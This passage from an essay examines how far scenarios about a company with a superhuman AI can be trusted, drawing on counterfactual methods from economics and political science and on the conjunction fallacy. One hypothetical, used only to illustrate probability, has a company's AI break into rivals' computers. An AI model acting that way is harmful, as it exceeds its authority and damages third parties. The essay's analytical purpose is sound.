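*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. Hospitals may have no good AI tool for sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to install a specialized program, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. The group adds that its own scenario, *AI 2027*, depends mainly on adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and that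 a laboratory faces few obstacles to using its own latest model.

The court data support both sides. People without lawyers adopted AI without waiting for any institution to approve it, as the AI Futures Project would expect. The courts have been as cautious as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and federal judges still may not draft opinions with AI. But the courts' slow adoption didn't keep their circumstances stable, and they now handle far more paperwork with the same methods. The background of a scenario stays unchanged only if everyone who affects it is slow to adopt AI.

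The same data give a rough idea of how long a stable background can last. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in the federal courts' 2023 fiscal year, when the self-represented share of filings was 11.4%, about the same as in the previous two decades. The share then rose to 14.5% and later to 16.8%, but the large increase in docket entries came only in 2025. A writer who assumed in late 2022 that chatbots would leave the federal courts unchanged would have been right for about a year and badly wrong after three. The interval could be much shorter for an AI that people could use without a Reddit guide. Anthropic's customers had no such interval in June 2026.

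## How much economists' answers change when the rest can adjust

Knowing that a scenario's background will change doesn't tell us how wrong the scenario's answer is. Economists have estimated the size of this kind of error because they often assume an unchanged world on purpose. A *partial equilibrium* analysis covers one market and holds prices and behaviour everywhere else fixed. A *general equilibrium* analysis lets all markets adjust to one another until nobody has a reason to change what they are doing.

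Suppose the law firm with the superhuman AI cuts the price of a contract from $2,000 to $20. In a partial analysis, economists estimate how many more contracts people will buy at today's wages and rents. In a general analysis, they also account for the lawyers who lose work and push wages down in other jobs, and for the clients who spend the money they save on something else. Economists have answered a few questions both ways, and sometimes the two answers are far apart.

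### A model with two variables

A toy model shows what determines the size of the error. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates of anything. An AI hits the economy with a shock of 1. The law responds to the change in the economy with strength *b*, and the economy responds to the change in the law with the same strength. If *E* is the total change in the economy and *L* the total change in the law, then

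*E* = 1 + *bL* and *L* = *bE*.

Putting the second equation into the first gives *E* = 1 + *b*²*E*, so

*E* = 1/(1 − *b*²).

A partial analysis keeps *L* at zero and gets a total of 1. If *b* is 0.5, the true total is 1.33, so the partial analysis misses a quarter of it. If *b* is 0.9, the true total is 5.26, and the partial analysis misses about four fifths. In general, it misses a share *b*² of the true total, so an analyst who accepts missing a tenth can hold the law fixed if *b* is below about 0.32.

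We can also add up the effect in rounds. The shock contributes 1, the law's first change and the economy's response to it add *b*², the next round adds *b*⁴, and so on. When *b* is 0.5, the rounds shrink quickly (1, 0.25, 0.06). When *b* is 1, every round adds another 1, and the total grows without limit. When *b* is above 1, each round is bigger than the one before. The formula still gives a number, such as −2.27 for *b* = 1.2, but the rounds don't add up to it. In a real economy, something outside the model, perhaps a shortage of electricity, would eventually stop the growth, and the answer would then depend on that limit.

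The total becomes very sensitive to *b* well before *b* reaches 1. Raising *b* from 0.9 to 0.95 increases the total from 5.26 to 10.26, so a small error in measuring the feedback can roughly double the answer.

Each round of reaction also takes time. If the legislature takes two years to react, the effect after one year is still 1, whatever *b* is. Even with *b* at 0.9, the total after three full rounds is only 3.0, a little over half its final value.

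Feedback can also work against the shock. If the changes in the law hold the economy back, the first equation becomes *E* = 1 − *bL*, and the total is 1/(1 + *b*²). The total is then 0.8 for *b* = 0.5 and 0.55 for *b* = 0.9, so the partial answer is now too large.

Holding the rest fixed is therefore a tolerable error when the feedback is weak, when it arrives after the date in question, or when every plausible strength of feedback gives the same answer. It is reasonable when estimating the cost of drafting a contract next month, because legislators are unlikely to do anything that changes that cost much by then. It is much less reasonable when predicting whether one company will control the economy within a year. A government would have strong reasons to react, and the export controls of June 2026 showed that it can do so without new legislation.

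The model also assumes that *b* is the same for small shocks and large ones. A legislature might ignore a technology that displaces 1% of workers and pass emergency laws over one that displaces 30%. An estimate of *b* from ordinary technologies could then be far too low for a superhuman AI.

### America without railways

The American economy of 1890 without railways is one of the counterfactuals economists have studied most. Robert Fogel estimated in 1964 that the country would have lost 2.7% of its output. He calculated what he called the *social saving*, roughly the extra cost of moving the goods of 1890 by river, canal and wagon instead of by rail. He allowed for some adjustment by assuming that farmers would abandon land too far from water and by considering which extra canals engineers could have built. Otherwise he kept production and shipping much as they were.

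Fogel thought that keeping people's behaviour fixed made his figure too high. Suppose a merchant sends 100 tons of goods by rail at $1 a ton, and a wagon would cost $3 a ton. If he sent all 100 tons by wagon, he would lose $200. But if delivery is worth only $2 a ton to him for 40 of those tons, he would stop sending them and lose $1 a ton on them instead of $2. His total loss would then be $160. People adjust to reduce their losses, so keeping their behaviour fixed should give an upper limit on the loss.

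Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck let much more adjust in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016). They measured each county's *market access*, which is high when the county can trade cheaply with many large markets. A new railway line changes market access even in distant counties that get no track, so comparing places with and without railways would miss part of the effect. They estimated how much farmland gained in value as market access improved between 1870 and 1890, and then calculated that farmland would lose 60% of its value if all the railways disappeared.

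That 60% fall in the value of farmland can't be compared directly with Fogel's 2.7%, which is a share of a year's national output. Converted into an annual loss, the fall comes to 3.2% of national output. So an analysis that let trade and population shift across the whole country reached a result close to that of one that kept most of them in place.

The answer changed much more when economists dropped an assumption about efficiency. Fogel, Donaldson and Hornbeck all assumed that firms expand until the last bit of material or labour adds exactly as much value as it costs. Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024), in *Growth Off the Rails*, checked this against the US Census of Manufactures and found that manufacturers in the average county spent only about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue. Some firms might have faced little competition and charged more than their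 costs, for example, while others might have been unable to borrow enough to expand. Either way, extra output would have been worth more than it cost to produce, and the railways increased output.

This makes Fogel's upper limit invalid. Suppose each ton the merchant delivers also lets a factory earn $4 more than its costs. When he stops sending 40 tons, the factory loses $160, which raises the total loss from $160 to $320. The estimate that kept shipments fixed was $200, which is now too low.

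Hornbeck and Rotemberg define national productivity as the value of output minus the cost of inputs, and report losses as a share of GDP. Their result depends heavily on how many people would have lived in an America without railways, since fewer immigrants would have come to a poorer country.

| Assumption about population in 1890 | Population | Productivity | Workers' welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
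| No change | 0% | −5.5% | −32.7% |
| No immigrants, and none of their white US-born children | −33% | −14% | −22% |
| People respond 77% as much as in the last row | −51% | −20% | −13% |
| Population falls until workers are as well off as before | −66% | −26.7% | 0% |

Unlike Fogel's estimate, these figures leave out the savings on transport itself, and they would be zero if output were worth exactly what its inputs cost. The authors therefore add the two estimates. With population unchanged, the total loss is 5.5% + 2.7% = 8.2%, about three times Fogel's estimate.

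The 26.7% is also easy to misread. It describes a much smaller country, and the calculation assumes that the remaining workers are no worse off. Workers suffer most in the first row, where productivity falls least. How much the railways mattered therefore depends on whether one measures the size of the economy or the standard of living.

Changing the assumption about population moves the estimate by 21 percentage points, far more than the statistical margin of error. The 99% confidence interval around the 26.7% runs from 24.67% to 26.87%, a width of about two points, and doesn't reflect how much the choice of background matters. A forecast about AI could likewise have a narrow margin of error within its assumed world and still change greatly if a different world were assumed.

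Some economic estimates for AI resemble Fogel's. Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", one of the papers Kulveit criticized, essentially multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the saving on that work. If cheap AI also leads firms to expand when their extra output is worth more than it costs to produce, this method will miss part of the gain. That part may not be small today, since Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the gap between revenue and costs in American manufacturing at about 0.3 in 1997, compared with roughly 0.2 in their nineteenth-century data. But AI could also draw workers and capital away from such firms, in which case the method would overstate the gain.

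The railway estimates also bear on the assumption that only one company has a superhuman AI. A technology's value depends on its best substitute. Fogel's extra canals would have recovered only 12% of the 26.7% loss, while railways at twice the price would have recovered 67% of it. If rivals offered an equally good AI at double the price, the economy could lose the company's AI and still keep much of the benefit. The company would then have far less power over its customers than we would expect from AI's total value.

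Even the fullest of these estimates holds a great deal fixed. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that railways don't change how efficiently a county turns inputs into output, and they leave out new inventions. Adding the early motor car that Fogel imagined would bring back Elster's dilemma, because it requires a theory of invention. A first estimate for railways can reasonably leave invention out, but it might be most of the effect of an AI that can do research.

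### A subsidy that nearly cancels itself out

Adjustment elsewhere can also make an effect almost disappear. Economists used to predict what a national tuition subsidy would do by comparing college enrolment in places with different fees. That method assumes the subsidy wouldn't change graduates' wages. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a $500 increase in the subsidy in a model of the American economy of the mid-1980s. Enrolment rose by 5.3% with wages fixed, but by only 0.46% when wages could adjust.

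The subsidy draws more people into college, which increases the supply of graduates and lowers their wages relative to everyone else's. Students who foresee this have less reason to enrol. People who stay out of college with or without the subsidy earn a little more because their skills become scarcer, but higher taxes cancel the gain. With a $5,000 subsidy, 2.5% of people switch into college, while 0.3% switch out because they now face higher taxes and lower graduate wages.

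These results come from a simulation, and the small effect depends on students forecasting wages correctly. When Heckman and colleagues assumed that students look only at current wages, the short-run effect was much closer to the partial-equilibrium figure. The partial-equilibrium analysis may therefore be the better guide to what people do in the short run, because they, like the analyst, ignore how wages will adjust.

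The study also shows that a partial analysis is exactly right when only one person's choice changes. Someone undecided about college would gain about 30% in earnings whether or not wages can adjust, because one more graduate doesn't change what graduates earn. The analysis goes wrong when many people change their choices at once. In the model, those who didn't go to college would have earned about 31% more if they had gone and wages had stayed the same. If everybody had to go, they would have earned about 71% *less* than they did without college. So feedback can change the direction of an effect as well as its size, which it couldn't do in the toy model with *b* below 1.

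Grace's courtroom, where AI lawyers on both sides cancel each other out, follows the same pattern. The company with the only superhuman AI can run as many copies of it as its computers allow. So although it is just one firm, in any market it enters it is more like the whole country going to college at once than like the single student.

This matters for forecasts of the company's income. Suppose it can supply 100 times as much legal work as people buy today. At today's prices it would take in 100 times what they now spend on lawyers. But to sell that much, it has to lower its price. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, selling 100 times as much multiplies revenue by

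100^(1 − 1/ε).

Revenue rises tenfold if ε = 2, stays the same if ε = 1, and falls to a hundredth of its original level if ε = 0.5, in which case the company would do better to sell less. Even in the most favourable of these cases, the forecast at fixed prices is ten times too high. The company could still become extremely rich, particularly if it entered many markets, but multiplying its capacity by today's wages is a poor way to estimate how rich.

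### When people see the change coming

The students in the tuition model respond to the wages they expect, so their behaviour changes when the policy does. Robert Lucas made this argument more generally in 1976. Uneasy Money's *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) explains that policymakers can't rely on a statistical relationship to persist once they adopt a policy that tries to exploit it. According to the blog, the main point was not entirely original, as Lucas acknowledged. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued something similar about inflation and unemployment.

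In many years of data, unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment in percent is

*u* = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In a simple example, unemployment falls from 6% to 5% when inflation is 4% but everybody expected 2%. A government that has seen only such years may conclude that it can keep unemployment at 5% by keeping inflation at 4%. But workers and firms will come to expect 4% and set wages and prices accordingly. Unemployment then returns to 6%, while inflation stays at 4%. The government's statistics were accurate, but they came from years when people expected 2% inflation.

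The same thing could happen to the law firm. Say that an insurer usually pays $5,000 to settle a weak claim, because fighting it would cost $10,000, and that 80% of weak claims have ended in a payment. Once filing costs almost nothing, an insurer known for paying will attract more claims. It will probably start to fight them, even at a loss, to discourage the next ones. A forecaster who predicts that a firm filing 100 times as many weak claims will collect 100 times as much would then probably be wrong, because the 80% comes from a time when few people could afford to bring such claims.

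People can also change their behaviour before the AI exists because they expect it, as the fall in computer science enrolment suggests. A relationship between enrolment and salaries estimated from earlier years could stop holding even if no superhuman AI is ever built.

Lucas's argument led economists to build models from things they hoped a policy wouldn't change, mainly what people want and what technology allows. They could then calculate how people would behave under a policy nobody had tried, as Heckman and colleagues did for tuition. A superhuman AI makes this harder because it changes what technology allows and, if Kulveit is right, might change what people want.

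However, the critique applies only to regularities that depend on what people expect. The electricity a chip uses doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, and people have kept buying more of what gets cheaper, even during wars, revolutions and changes of government. We also can't tell from the critique how large the error will be in a particular case. Someone who uses it against a scenario still has to explain who would behave differently and why that would change the answer.

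### How far the case lies from the data

A forecast can also fail because nothing like the imagined case has ever happened. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, proved that the further a case lies from the data, the more the answer depends on the choice of statistical model. They also proposed simple tests of how serious this dependence is. The best known checks whether the case falls inside the *convex hull* of the observed cases. For one variable, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest observed value. For two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. In general, a case is inside if it is a weighted average of observed cases, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

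In the invented example below, the first three rows are past cases in which a technology cut the cost of some kind of work in some share of all jobs, and unemployment then rose. Two rules fit the size of the rise in these cases, apart from rounding. The first multiplies the share of jobs by the cut in cost, both in percent, and divides by 200. The second adds 0.048 times the share of jobs to 0.0088 times the cut in cost.

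| Case | Jobs affected | Cut in cost | Rise in unemployment, multiplying | Rise in unemployment, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Narrow but deep | 2% | 80% | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Broad but shallow | 40% | 10% | 2.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate | 14% | 30% | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Superhuman AI | 40% | 80% | 16 points | 2.6 points |

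The moderate technology is the average of the three past cases, so it lies inside the hull. The AI lies outside it. One past technology affected 40% of jobs and another cut costs by 80%, but none did both. For the AI, one rule predicts mass unemployment and the other a mild recession, and we can't tell from the data which is right. The two predictions differ by thirteen points for the AI and by a little over one point for the moderate technology. Even inside the hull, a good answer isn't guaranteed, especially with only three observations.

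A forecaster can apply the test without choosing a model, because it uses the characteristics of the cases but not their outcomes. If a case fails, King and Zeng conclude that the results are sensitive to at least some modelling choices that have no basis in evidence. This does not mean the answer is wrong. A sound theory can still support predictions beyond the data, as when engineers calculate the path of a new spacecraft. But King and Zeng argue in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to criticism of their tests, that researchers are usually not certain of the right form of the model, or that it applies to the new case. In that situation, they argue, checks based on the data are much better than assuming the model is correct.

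The railway studies had to go beyond their data too. Counties differed in market access, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg could observe how much more a county produced when its access improved. But every county belonged to a country with railways, and they point out that comparisons between counties can't by themselves give the national loss, so they needed the model to calculate it. They also calculated milder cases, such as a country still using only the railways of 1880, where productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6% lower. That case is much closer to a world that existed, so the estimate depends less on the model.

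By this test, an AI that beats the best humans at every cognitive task is an extreme counterfactual, since no observed economy has contained one. Narrower questions are closer to what we have observed. Programs have overtaken the best human players at Go, and we have several years of data on courts whose users have AI. But whenever AI has taken over one kind of work, the people who did it could still look for another kind, so we can learn little from these data about what happens when there is no other work to switch to.

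The test's result also depends on how the forecaster describes the case. The law firm's AI has precedents if it is described as "a large fall in the price of legal help", but none if it is described as "a lawyer who can predict every judge". The variables have to be chosen before the test is applied, so two people can apply it correctly to the same AI and disagree. To settle the disagreement, they would need a theory of which features of the AI affect the answer.

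A slow takeoff would make today's world the wrong background, but it would also give forecasters more evidence. Each new system along the way would add observations, and the last step to the superhuman AI might be short enough to forecast from them. In a fast takeoff, forecasters would have hardly any more evidence than they have now.

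## Rules that historians and political scientists set for imagined worlds

Historians have even less evidence than the economists who study railways, because no war or revolution happens twice. They can't compare the 1914 that led to a world war with a 1914 that stayed peaceful, so many of them imagine the missing case. Political scientists have tried to write down rules for doing this well. They intended the rules for studying the past, but most apply equally to imagining a company that acquires a superhuman AI.

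In 1905 Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, defended imagining how history might have gone differently. Countless things shaped German history, and Weber argued that a historian who wants to know how much Otto von Bismarck's decision to take Prussia to war with Austria in 1866 mattered has to form some view of what would have happened without it. He was answering the historian Eduard Meyer, who thought that question idle.

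### Studies with too few cases

James Fearon argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991) that political scientists who study only a few cases depend on counterfactual judgements, whether or not they say so. A researcher who thinks that C caused E but can't run an experiment can look for other real cases, some of them without C, and see whether E happened there. Otherwise, the researcher has to imagine the original case without C and judge whether E would still have happened.

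Researchers use imaginary cases partly because they have too few real ones. A study's *degrees of freedom* are the number of cases, minus the number of proposed causes, minus one. A study with one case and one proposed cause has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 degrees of freedom, too few to estimate anything. The researcher has to add cases, and if there are no suitable historical ones, the added cases must be imaginary.

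The great powers have not fought one another since 1945. Many people credit nuclear weapons, while the political scientist John Mueller credits memories of the Second World War and the superpowers' contentment with what they had. No earlier period had nuclear weapons, so the two sides can only argue about what the postwar world would have been like without them.

Researchers often leave the imagined case vague. Alfred Stepan explained Brazil's military coup of 1964 partly by the choices of President João Goulart, who lost the army's support when he treated naval mutineers leniently. This implies that a different choice might have prevented the coup. Fearon thinks Stepan should have said more about what would have happened in Brazil if Goulart had chosen differently. If no civilian could have governed for long, Goulart's choices mattered less than they seem to.

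Studies of many cases have the same problem. Researchers who compare hundreds of voters must assume that if the Democrats among them had been Republicans, the other influences on their votes would not have differed systematically. AI forecasters are in a worse position than any of these researchers, who at least know how one version of events turned out.

Fearon judges which counterfactuals are worth posing by cotenability, the requirement he takes from Goodman. Some scholars blame the First World War on a "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage. Scott Sagan replied that leaders who believed in defence would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war. If he is right, we can't imagine 1914 without that belief and keep everything else the same.

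Elster rejected counterfactuals whose antecedents a good theory rules out. Fearon is more permissive on this point and thinks it doesn't matter whether a cause had to occur. A critic must identify something else that would have been different and explain how it would have changed the outcome. By this standard, a critic of the company example could object that its rivals would have AIs nearly as good, so its customers could go elsewhere, but not merely that no company could ever get so far ahead.

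Fearon expects small causes, such as a single policy decision, to pass this test more often than big ones such as nationalism. We often know from records that leaders considered several options, and we can imagine them choosing a different one without changing much else.

According to Levy's *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (2015), Fearon later added a limit on how far a counterfactual should reach. Even a grid of cells that change by simple fixed rules can behave regularly at first and unpredictably later, so Fearon would judge a counterfactual only over a range of time and space small enough that separate mechanisms don't interact. The cost of drafting a contract next month falls within that range, but control of the whole economy after a year probably does not.

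### Tetlock and Belkin's six rules

The best-known list of rules comes from Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*.

Their first rule is to specify clearly both the antecedent (the imagined change) and the outcome. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) explains that this also means changing one cause at a time. "If Franz Ferdinand had survived Sarajevo, there would have been no war" is too vague. Levy points out that Austria might have reacted differently if the assassin had missed the archduke but killed his wife than if nobody had attacked them. "No war" could mean no world war or no war between Austria and Serbia, either that summer or for several years.

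The list also includes *cotenability*, which requires the principles that lead from the antecedent to the outcome to be consistent with the antecedent and with one another. Tetlock and Belkin give the example of Elster's objection to the early motor cars in Fogel's counterfactual.

Virmajoki thinks this is too strict. Suppose that a bacterial culture doubles every hour and has grown from 1,000 to 4,000 bacteria in two hours. If it had 8,000 now, it would have 16,000 in an hour. The culture couldn't have reached 8,000 yet at that growth rate, but we can still make this prediction because we imagine somebody adding the extra bacteria and then apply the usual rule. This reply to Elster works here because the extra bacteria don't alter the rate of doubling, whereas a superhuman AI might well alter the rate at which AI improves.

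Under the *minimal-rewrite rule*, a writer should change as few well-established historical facts as possible. Changing a few disputed ballots in Florida is enough to make Al Gore president in 2001. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have required decades of different history, and Levy notes that if the Cold War never happened in that scenario, we could not tell whether democracy or something else had prevented it. A small change may not alter the outcome, however. Frank Harvey studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers and the pressures on him, and concluded that Gore, like Bush, would probably have gone to war in Iraq.

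The reasoning should also be *consistent with established theory*. Niall Ferguson argued that a more militaristic Germany might have averted the First World War, because a stronger Germany would have felt safer and shown more restraint. Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, replied that Ferguson gave no grounds for this principle, and that a larger army could just as easily have made German leaders more confident of winning. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that every school of thought can produce counterfactuals that support its own views. Virmajoki is less worried, because working through a case under several theories shows which histories our present knowledge allows.

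Assassinations are the easiest illustration of *consistency with statistics*. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed, since which ones succeed is largely a matter of luck. They found that success affected the likelihood of war, which supports the claim that replacing one leader can matter. Few regularities in politics are that well supported. Tetlock and Belkin note that critics of the "democratic peace", the idea that democracies don't fight one another, have questioned its samples, definitions and treatment of other causes.

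Finally, the principles should have *testable implications* in the real world. Without them, Tetlock and Belkin write, counterfactuals "leave us marooned in hypothetical worlds of our own subjective making". After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many American officials believed that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not have sent the missiles if President Kennedy had acted more firmly the year before. If so, Soviet sources should show that Khrushchev doubted Kennedy's resolve. Evidence that became available in the Gorbachev era suggested instead that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared an invasion of Cuba. By then the belief had influenced American policy, including the decision to intervene in Vietnam.

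### Plausible worlds and miracle worlds

Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?*, argues that different imagined worlds need different standards. A *plausible world* is one that readers can accept as a real possibility. Ronald Reagan's death in 1981 is plausible because the bullet that hit him needed only to lodge a few millimetres closer to a vital organ. A *miracle world* is one that was very unlikely or impossible. Lebow's most extreme example, taken from Tetlock and Belkin, is that if the Bosnians had been blue-nosed dolphins, NATO would not have allowed their slaughter. Readers can use this impossible world to ask whether the victims' religion made the West slower to help.

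A small change is not always a plausible one. The philosopher Blaise Pascal suggested that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. Lebow objects because nothing in the circumstances would have given her a different nose, not because a nose is too trivial to matter. An imagined change can also require more than it seems to. Quarantines might have saved many lives during the Black Death, but people would first have had to believe that human action could stop the disease, and rulers would have needed the power to halt trade.

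Lebow thinks miracle worlds, which don't have to be realistic, are useful for developing theories, for judging whether a policy or an invention did more good than harm, and for making people consider questions they would otherwise ignore. He counts Mueller's world without nuclear weapons as a miracle world, because preventing their invention would require changing a century of science and politics.

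Lebow finds the usual rules too restrictive even for plausible worlds. Political science has hardly any established laws, so strict rules about theory and statistics would exclude most of the interesting cases. The most believable turning points are illnesses, accidents and undelivered messages, which no theory of politics covers. Epidemiologists routinely give a virus an arbitrary virulence, without deriving it from a theory, to see which treatments would contain it. Lebow also repeats an objection by the political scientist Steven Weber to Fearon's limit on distance. To know that a change is minimal, we would already have to know its consequences, and then "we would no longer need counterfactuals".

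Lebow's own list of eight rules therefore leaves out statistical consistency and testable implications. On theory, he asks only that writers name the theories and findings they rely on. This is reasonable given that he mostly wants to open people's minds. The rules are less useful to a forecaster because, as he says himself, they can weed out poor counterfactuals but can't validate good ones.

In another respect Lebow is stricter than Tetlock and Belkin, because he insists that changes interact. He compares history to a spring mattress, in which pressing on one spring moves the others. Richard Nixon, who was more hawkish than Kennedy, narrowly lost the 1960 election to him. If Nixon had won, he would probably have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. He might also seem likely to have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but if the earlier intervention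 had brought down Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

Rivals also react. The German plan Ferguson had in mind would have added 300,000 men to the army. If France and Russia had each replied with 150,000, Germany would have been no stronger relative to its enemies than before. A company is in the same position if it doubles its computing power while two equal competitors each add half as much.

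Lebow applies this standard to Mueller too. Mueller went through the actual Cold War, crisis by crisis, to see what would have changed without nuclear weapons. Lebow objects that the Cuban missile crisis would not have occurred, because Khrushchev would have had no reason to send conventional missiles to Cuba. This objection seems to conflict with Lebow's view that miracle worlds needn't pass any test of realism. He seems to mean that a writer may start from an impossible world but must then reason properly about what happens in it.

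Events can also return to their old course. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think Spain would almost certainly have conquered England in 1588 if the Armada had landed an army, but that England would have freed itself fairly soon under Philip II's less capable successor. Levy gives an example from the Vietnam War. People often cite a 1965 attack on the American base at Pleiku as a cause of escalation, but the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy said that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon have come along. Similarly, if several laboratories are close to a superhuman AI, the failure of one company's training run would affect who gets the AI first, but hardly whether anyone gets it.

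### Scoring the company example

The company example, here called the lone-AI version, is easier to judge beside an alternative, the rivals version. In the rivals version, several companies have spent years building steadily better AIs. One company was the first to build one that beats the best humans at every cognitive task, and two others are three months behind. Employers, courts and legislators have already adjusted to the earlier, weaker AIs. The question is still whether the leading company will control the economy within a year.

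| Rule | Lone-AI version | Rivals version |
|---|---|---|
| Clear specification | One change, but "control" and the number of copies are undefined | Many changes, with the same terms undefined |
| Cotenability | Fails over the year, because rivals and governments would react | Passes if the writer works out their reactions |
| Minimal rewrite | Passes if one new idea is enough to build the AI | Further from today, but by smaller steps |
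| Theory | Conflicts with theories of gradual progress | Conflicts with theories of a sudden jump |
| Statistics | No precedent for such a lead | Fits recent gaps between leading AIs; no precedent for the economic effects |
| Testable implications | Few before the AI arrives | Several, such as gaps that stay small |

One advantage of the lone-AI version is that only the AI changes, so any difference in the outcome must come from it. In the rivals version, if the company fails to take control, the reason might be its rivals, new laws or customers who have learned to bargain.

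The minimal-rewrite rule is a reason to start from today's world, and cotenability is a reason to give up much of that world soon afterwards. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the minimal-rewrite rule applies only to the antecedent, as Levy notes. It justifies assuming that rival laboratories are unchanged on the morning the AI appears, but not that they are still unchanged six months later.

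Even for that first morning, the rule doesn't clearly favour today's world. Levy adds that a rewrite is better when its antecedent was more likely beforehand. Franz Ferdinand's survival is a good antecedent because the plot was more likely to fail than to succeed. A writer who follows this advice should choose the most likely route to a superhuman AI, not the one with the fewest differences from today. If Christiano is right, that route passes through years of weaker AIs, so the rivals version is the better rewrite even though it changes more. If Yudkowsky is right, the lone-AI version may be both the more likely one and the one that changes less.

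A defender of the lone-AI scenario can set some reactions aside. Virmajoki considers what he would have eaten one morning if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. He would have eaten bread, and it would miss the point to say that the oatmeal's mysterious disappearance would have made him paranoid. A writer may likewise assume that the company's staff accept the AI and don't suspect sabotage, since their suspicion would be a reaction to the AI's unexplained appearance. But the rivals' efforts to catch up are a reaction to the AI itself, so the writer can't remove them without changing the question.

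Assuming that rivals stay unchanged also makes evidence harder to find. Virmajoki points out that if a cause has always had certain effects, a scenario that keeps the cause but blocks the effects has no precedent. A writer who assumes that every competitor stays unchanged for a year can't use any record of how AI companies behave, including the recent record of laboratories overtaking one another within weeks.

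The rivals version can also turn out to be wrong before anyone builds the AI. If one laboratory moved a year ahead of the others and stayed there, the version's account of competition would probably be wrong. If AI came close to beating people at every cognitive task while employers and courts carried on as usual, its account of how society adjusts would probably be wrong too. The lone-AI version makes hardly any claims about the years before the AI, so little of it can be checked early enough to be useful.

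To get these gains, the writer of the rivals version has to decide how many rivals there are, how far behind they are, how fast AI is improving, whether the rivals' AIs act independently of the leader's, and what governments have already done. If each of these five questions has three reasonable answers, there are 3⁵ = 243 versions of the story.

Some of a scenario's settings could determine the answer. A three-month lead makes the leader about 1.8 times as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every 3.6 months, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every half month. A writer who simply picks one of these speeds makes an assumption as important as assuming there are no rivals, and readers may notice it less because the rest of the story is so realistic.

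Lebow suggests a way to deal with the low probability of long chains of events. He imagines that Mozart lives to 65 and founds an artistic movement that weakens nationalism, so that neither world war nor the Holocaust takes place. If each of the five steps has a 50% chance, this particular future has only about a 3% chance. But a longer life for Mozart might still have made today's world very different in some other way. Writers should therefore state whether they are predicting one specific world, a set of worlds that share some feature, or just a world unlike the real one. "The company will not be alone for a year" could be true in most of the 243 versions, even if none of them is likely to happen as written.

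A writer can also work backwards from the outcome. The historian Paul Schroeder asked what would have had to change for Europe to avoid the First World War, and concluded that the changes were too many and too difficult. Lebow, who starts from the near failure of the assassination, thinks the war was avoidable, so careful use of counterfactuals doesn't guarantee agreement. But Schroeder's question is still useful to ask about the company. For it to control the economy within a year, its rivals would have to stay behind, its customers would have to lack good substitutes, and governments would have to refrain from using powers like the export controls of June 2026. In the lone-AI version, the writer assumes from the start that the first two conditions hold all year, while in the rivals version, the writer has to explain how all three could come about.

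## How well people predict what happens in imagined worlds

We have three sources of evidence on how often scenarios that follow the rules for counterfactuals are right: experiments on how people judge stories, simulated worlds that researchers can run more than once, and two AI scenarios old enough to compare with what happened.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable. If B is an outcome and A is an event added to the story, then

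P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(B).

In the company example, "the company will control the economy within a year" is at least as likely as "the company's AI will break into its rivals' computers, and the company will control the economy within a year". The first statement is true whenever the second is, and also if the company takes control without a break-in.

People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake called the *conjunction fallacy*. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman reported an example in 1983. Their subjects were 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension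 of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second.

The analysts who read the longer story gave it more than three times the probability that the other group gave the shorter one, although the longer story can't be more likely. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one version, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion.

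Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. Suppose an invasion has a 2% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of leading to a suspension of diplomatic relations. The chance of both is 0.4%, but someone who starts from the 20% may not lower it enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is.

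The effect is strongest when the added cause is plausible but people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. In another experiment, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, the figure was 50%. A writer who explains how the company's AI takes over the economy supplies the same kind of motive and method.

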